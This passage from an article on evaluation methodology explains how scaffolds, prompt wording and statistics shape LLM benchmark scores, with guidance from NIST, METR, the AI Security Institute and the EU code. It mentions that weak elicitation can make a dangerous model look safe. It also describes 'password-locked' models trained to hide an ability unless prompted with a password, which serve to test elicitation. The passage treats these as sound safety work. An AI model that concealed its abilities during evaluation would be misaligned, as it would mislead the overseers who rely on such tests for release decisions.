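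ARC Prize tries to avoid such distortion by using the same procedure for everyone, so that no test-taker gets extra information or a strategy. But the same procedure can affect people and models differently. A person who plays ten moves remembers the reasoning behind them, whereas the official setup in July deleted a model's reasoning after each move. People also see a picture, while the model receives the same grid as text.

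The comparison with people also depends on which human figure is used. ARC Prize states that people can solve all of the games, and the human baseline on the scale is 100%. But OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%, because the score also depends on efficiency. Depending on two software settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored either 13.3%, far below that average, or 38.3%, fairly close to it.

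### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A poor scaffold does the most harm when developers take a low score as evidence that a model is safe. Developers test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the results can influence whether they release it and with what safeguards. If a poor scaffold makes the model fail these tests, they may release a dangerous model without enough protection. A poor scaffold usually does much less harm in a mathematics test.

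Users can also keep improving elicitation after evaluators finish. ARC Prize listed GPT-5.6's score on July 9, 2026, and on July 29 OpenAI published two improved settings, both already available to API customers. Zeng and colleagues raised the score much further without changing the model's weights. The games are harmless, and we can't assume gains of the same size in hacking or biology. But a similar gain on a dangerous task would increase the risk without a new model to prompt another round of tests.

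Testing every model with the same setup could also make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability and a developer had to add safeguards to any model that scored above 60%. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 (81.2%) would need safeguards but Gemini 4 Argon (49.8%) would not. On the adapted setup, both would need them because both score far above 60%.

For these tests, evaluators also have to decide whose knowledge the scaffold should represent. A novice may depend on the model to find a method, while an expert may already have a correct algorithm and need the model only to execute it. A test that doesn't supply a method could therefore underestimate the danger from experts, and one that does could overestimate what the model would enable a novice to do.

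## How should an evaluator control for scaffold quality?

An evaluator can control for scaffold quality by testing a model on the same items with several scaffolds that differ in known ways. The evaluator first needs to decide what to claim about the model, because the choice of scaffolds depends on it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also starts with this decision. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote it as a guide for outside evaluators.

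### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | Suitable scaffold |
|---|---|
| The model can solve the problem unaided | The goal and the answer format, with freedom to write out steps but no procedure |
| The model can carry out a given procedure | The same correct algorithm for every model |
| This is the best score the model can reach | A separate prompt for each model, tuned with equal effort |

GPT-4's block-stacking score without help supports the first kind of claim, and its score with the universal algorithm supports the second.

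METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes a similar distinction in its elicitation guidelines. If a model fails because it lacks a fact that one line in every prompt could supply, such as the current date, METR calls the failure "spurious" and lets the evaluator fix it. If the model needs a hint specific to one task, the failure counts as real. By that standard, writing a counting procedure into the parity prompt would hide a real failure to solve the problem unaided.

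The International Network recommends grading all models' answers the same way, whatever the claim. It is less strict about prompts, because a prompt that suits a model poorly shows little about what the model could do with a better one. Even for a claim about execution, the weakest model in the comparison should be able to carry out each step of a shared algorithm.

### Checking the scaffold before use

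A good way to check a step template is to write it as a short program with two functions. The update function receives only the last written state and the next piece of input, and returns the next state. The answer function receives only the final state. If the template refers to earlier lines, the functions can receive those too. Because the program can't look back at the original list, it avoids a mistake that a person checking the steps by hand can make without noticing.

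The evaluator then runs the program on every short input and looks for two inputs that end in the same state but have different answers. The template that counts forward moves on the ring fails this test. Of the 27 possible lists of three moves, only the list of three forward moves has a count that determines the final position.

The program also gives the highest score the template allows. If all moves are equally likely, a model that kept the forward count perfectly and then guessed the most likely position would be right on 13 of the 27 lists, or 48%. It would be right about 29% of the time with ten moves and about 22% with twenty. GPT-4o scored 26% with this template on lists of 10 to 20 moves, which is about what a model would score if it followed the template perfectly.

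The same program can write the worked examples for the prompt, which prevents mistakes like the wrong sums that went unnoticed in the BIG-Bench Hard prompts. Running it on any examples already in the prompt would also reveal conflicting conventions, such as counting positions from 0 in one place and from 1 in another.

The evaluator can't tell from the program whether a model can execute the steps, and so has to test each step in isolation. Pushkin and Abbé did this for Checker Jumping, with 50 attempts at each step.

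Fifty attempts are enough to detect a step that fails half the time, but too few to establish that a step is reliable enough for a long task. A model that makes no errors in 50 attempts could still have an error rate of up to 5.8% (the upper 95% limit), and at that rate on every step it would complete a 35-step task only 12% of the time. For long tasks, the evaluator needs thousands of attempts, which can be spread over steps of the same kind.

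Multiplying the accuracies of the separate steps gives a predicted score for the whole task. If the real score is much lower, the cause is probably a problem that arises only when the model does the steps together, such as losing track of the state or getting distracted by earlier text. Researchers call this shortfall the compositionality gap. The real score can also be higher than predicted. For example, GPT-5.2 got past its hardest Checker Jumping step more easily when it started a few moves earlier.

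### The comparison arms

Each scaffold in the comparison is one arm of the experiment. The table shows arms for the parity task and what the model should write in each one for the list a, b, a, a, b.

| Arm | Instruction | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Give only the answer | None |
| Generic chain of thought | "Think step by step" | The model's choice |
| Correct algorithm | Write the running count of a's | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 |
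| Degraded, large last step | Write whether each letter is an a | yes, no, yes, yes, no |
| Degraded, wrong rule | Write the running count, starting from 1 instead of 0 | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 |
| Irrelevant steps | Number the letters | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The difference in score between the generic prompt and the direct answer measures how much the model gains from steps it chooses itself. Any further gain with the correct algorithm measures how much being told the procedure helps. Numbering the letters produces text of the same length and form as the running count but records nothing about the a's. If numbering raises the score as much as the running count does, the model is benefiting from the extra tokens or the tidy layout.

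Degraded steps are most informative when they differ from the correct algorithm in only one way. Here the wrong rule changes only the starting number, so a model that follows it perfectly gets every answer wrong, while one that ignores it can still get them all right. A score near 50% is harder to interpret because the model may be guessing or may be following the rule on half the lists. Its score with the correct algorithm helps distinguish the two.

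Everything else should stay the same, including the items, the input format and the wording of the question. This is hard in practice. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three test setups on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the harder tasks with a simple loop called ReAct and 84% with a setup that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. But the ReAct setup also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the 28-point gap measures the tools as well as the division of work.

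All arms need the same token limit, and the evaluator should check that the limit doesn't favour one of them. METR made this check for two test setups in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task in both, but with Claude Code its results were still improving near the limit. METR repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens, and the result barely changed. Arms with the same limit can still use different numbers of tokens, so the evaluator should also report how many each one used.

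The arms also need to cover a range of task lengths. If good steps cut the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5%, and errors are independent, the gain is 9 points on a task of 20 steps, 24 points on 100 steps and 17 points on 300 steps, although the benefit per step stays the same. A pilot test can identify lengths at which scores are neither close to zero nor close to perfect.

### Did the model follow the steps?

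When the steps are visible, a program can compare each line with the expected one, then sort the answers into four groups by whether the model followed the steps and whether its answer was right. If the model often reached the right answer without following the steps, an evaluator could learn little about the scaffold from the score.

The main result should include the answers that departed from the scaffold's steps. A model may depart more often on hard items. If so, dropping those answers would leave items that are easier than average and make the scaffold look better than it is. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who stop taking a drug. They usually compare everyone who was assigned the drug with everyone who wasn't, and separately report results for the patients who took it.

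Reading the failures also uncovers technical faults. METR looked at tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than its own setups, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers for containing extra spaces or line breaks. Fixing such faults mostly raises the scores of the arm whose failures the evaluator reads, so it is fairer to read failures from every arm. Faults can also hide an effect. In Starace's data, one provider's software error occurred mainly in the more structured setups, and excluding the affected runs widened the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 from 14 points to 28.

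Hidden reasoning makes these checks much harder. There are several partial remedies:

- Turn reasoning off, if the model allows it, and see whether the effect of the scaffold changes.
- Send one step per call, so that the software carries the state and the model can't replace the whole procedure. This measures the accuracy of single steps and not the ability to keep track of a long task.
- Ask for the result of an invented procedure, such as a random table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. If the order of the inputs matters, a familiar shortcut is unlikely to give the same answer.
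- Ask the developer for access. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, includes chains of thought in the access that evaluation teams should receive where appropriate.

Asking the model to list the states in its answer is weaker evidence, since it may write them afterwards.

### Choosing a prompt without inflating the score

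Trying many prompts and reporting the best score exaggerates a model's ability, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose every prompt has a true accuracy of 70% and the evaluator tests each on a fresh sample of items. The table shows how many points above 70% the best score will be, on average.

| Prompts tried | 100 items each | 1,000 items each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
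| 10 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 10.3 | 3.3 |

If all the prompts are tested on the same items, their scores tend to be correlated, which makes the bias smaller. A correlation of 0.5, for instance, reduces it from 7.1 points to 5.0. The bias can also distort a ranking, because trying fifty prompts on one model and only one on another gives the first model an unfair advantage.

An evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. The International Network suggests 2 to 5 items for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, with no overlap. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of items matters more. For tasks like parity, a program can generate as many new items as the evaluator needs.

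Aali and colleagues separated their data in this way when they tuned each prompt. The optimisers compared prompts on validation questions and never used the test questions.

### How many items?

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a difference between 80% accuracy with one scaffold and 90% with another. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power of the test) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each arm has different items, the number needed per arm is approximately

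n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196,

or about 200. A difference half as large, between 80% and 85%, needs about 900 items per arm.

Testing both scaffolds on the same items usually reduces the number of items needed. McNemar's test then compares the scaffolds using only the items that the model gets right with one and wrong with the other. If the scaffolds made no difference, these items should split about evenly between the two. The table gives the approximate number of items needed to detect the same 10-point difference.

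| Right only with the better scaffold | Right only with the worse scaffold | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 8% | 202 |
| 14% | 4% | 139 |
| 12% | 2% | 108 |

In the top row, the two results are independent, so pairing saves nothing. The more the same items are hard under both scaffolds, the more pairing saves. A pilot test gives a rough idea of which row applies.

Aali and colleagues used McNemar's test and corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction matters when an evaluation has many arms and lengths, because at the 5% significance level, twenty tests of scaffolds that make no difference will produce one false positive on average.

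### Several wordings of the same steps

Adding more test items won't show whether an effect comes from a scaffold's steps or from their wording. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, using 6.5 million instances. Different paraphrases led to very different scores and changed how the models compared with one another.

Suppose accuracy averages 85% but varies between wordings with an illustrative standard deviation of 4 points. The table shows the 95% margin of error for the average over all possible wordings.

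| Wordings | Items per wording | Total answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.1 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 7.9 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.3 points |

Using ten wordings of the scaffold instead of one cuts the margin of error by more than half without extra compute, while using ten times as many items barely reduces it. With one wording per arm, the choice of wording alone would give the difference between two arms a margin of error of about 11 points.

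The evaluator should check that every paraphrase keeps the same step template, since a small change in wording can alter the steps. "Keep a running count" and "write down the running count" are similar, but only the second is an instruction to record the state.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different summary measures for different purposes. For measuring unaided ability or execution, the average score across wordings and the spread of those scores seem the most useful. For measuring the best attainable score, the evaluator can pick the best wording, as long as the final test uses new items. PromptEval, another method from 2024, requires fewer model runs because it tests each wording on only some of the items and estimates the missing results with a statistical model.

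An evaluator can account for differences among both items and wordings with a mixed model, a form of regression that treats the items in a test as a sample from a larger population, so that the margin of error covers new items as well. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends mixed models for separating differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In its example, a set of models averaged about 83% on both a task about tables and a task about logical validity, but they answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions. The example doesn't involve wording, but an evaluator can treat wordings as a sample in the same way.

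### Does the scaffold help some models more than others?

To compare models, the evaluator also needs to estimate the interaction, the difference between one model's gain from a scaffold and another's. If model A rises from 70% to 90% and model B from 70% to 80%, the interaction is 10 points. Detecting it takes about 530 items for each combination of model and scaffold if each combination is tested on different items. The number is this large because the estimate combines the errors of four scores. A study large enough to show that a scaffold works may therefore be too small to show that it helps one model more than another.

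Starace tested whether the effect of the test setup depended on the model by fitting a mixed-effects model to results from five language models and three setups. Letting each language model respond differently to the setups improved the fit by a chi-squared value of 83, where chance alone would give about 8. Starace had preregistered a prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive to the setup. The results contradicted this on the harder tasks, where the most capable Anthropic model in the study had the largest gap between setups once Starace excluded the faulty runs.

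Starace also reports the gap between each model's best and worst setup, which is a less reliable measure. The gap can't be negative, so noise tends to inflate it. If three setups all had a true accuracy of 80%, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 4 points on average over 258 independent attempts per setup, the number used on the harder tasks. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap on those tasks is therefore weak evidence of an effect, even though its confidence interval excludes zero.

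An interaction can also exist on one scale and not on another. If a scaffold triples two models' odds of a right answer, the one at 50% rises 25 points to 75%, while the one at 90% rises only 6 points to 96%. Mixed models like Starace's use odds, while most tables report points. It is safest to report both and to be cautious about any interaction that appears on only one scale.

### Current guidance on elicitation

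Official guidance mostly concerns elicitation in general. In January 2026, the US agency announced a draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results. The International Network's document builds on that draft and adds more detail on elicitation. The Network asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, and why they chose the final one.

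The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the British government's evaluators run these tests. Their checklist includes a suitable baseline, a choice of analysis and a pilot study, and they report both techniques that worked and techniques that failed. They also relate elicitation to the skills and resources of different malicious users, which helps an evaluator choose between a novice's prompt and an expert's.

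The EU code sets a higher standard for the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's chapter, developers who sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, elicit the model's abilities as well as people who might misuse it could, and test the model the way they expect others to use it. If an attacker could plausibly supply a correct algorithm, a test with only a generic prompt would not meet that standard.

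METR's 2024 guidelines are more specific about when to stop fixing failures. The evaluator works through the causes of failure on a development set until no major ones remain, or until the five biggest are fixed and only new kinds are appearing. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses, and it had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

### Cost, overfitting and the evaluator's skill

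A full design with six arms, five wordings, four lengths and 200 items requires 24,000 answers per model. Giving each item only one of the five wordings in each arm reduces this to 4,800. That is still too many for large agent tasks, for which Starace suggests running at least one alternative setup, which is often enough to expose a fragile score. The evaluator's time can cost more than the computing. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning test setups for two of the models in its study of task length.

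Automatic tuning is often not worth the effort. Aali and colleagues found that, on average, it added almost nothing to the scores models got when asked to reason step by step. One exception was GPT-4o on the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions, where it scored 67.6% with that request, 71.1% with tuned examples and 73.2% with GEPA, another optimiser. An evaluator can reasonably start with a simple prompt and tune it only if a few more points would change the conclusion.

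Tuning can also overfit, producing a prompt that works well on the tuning items but on little else. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning sign. The evaluator should also include the original prompt in the final test, because a tuned prompt can do worse, as one of Llama 3.3's did on MMLU-Pro. For step templates, the evaluator can also check for overfitting by testing longer tasks than those used for tuning.

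The objection that an optimised scaffold measures the evaluator's skill is harder to answer. It is weakest for claims about how well a model executes an algorithm, where the evaluator supplies a checked algorithm and says so. But any claim about the best attainable score depends on the evaluator's skill at finding prompts, and no amount of data removes that dependence. The result is best described as a lower limit on that score, reported with the effort spent finding the prompt.

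To test how well an evaluator has drawn out a model's abilities, METR recommends asking another team to try to beat the score and running the whole procedure on a reference model with known abilities. It also suggests using a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluator's methods can't bring out an ability a model is known to have, a low score on another model is poor evidence that the ability is missing.

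### Reporting checklist

- The claim: unaided problem solving, execution of a given procedure, or best attainable score.
- The full text of every prompt, including all wordings and worked examples.
- The program that checks the step template, and the highest score the template allows.
- The accuracy of single steps, with the number of attempts.
- The model version, provider, reasoning setting, sampling settings, tools and test setup.
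- The token limit and the tokens used in each arm, including hidden reasoning where the provider reports it.
- The number of prompts tried on each model, the time spent on tuning, and the items used to choose the final prompt.
- Accuracy for every arm and length, with the spread over wordings and over repeated attempts.
- The share of answers that followed the prescribed steps, or a statement that the reasoning was hidden.
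- Paired differences between arms, with margins of error and the number of comparisons.
- For comparisons of models, the interaction in both points and odds.
- Technical faults, excluded or rescored answers, and the results with and without those changes.
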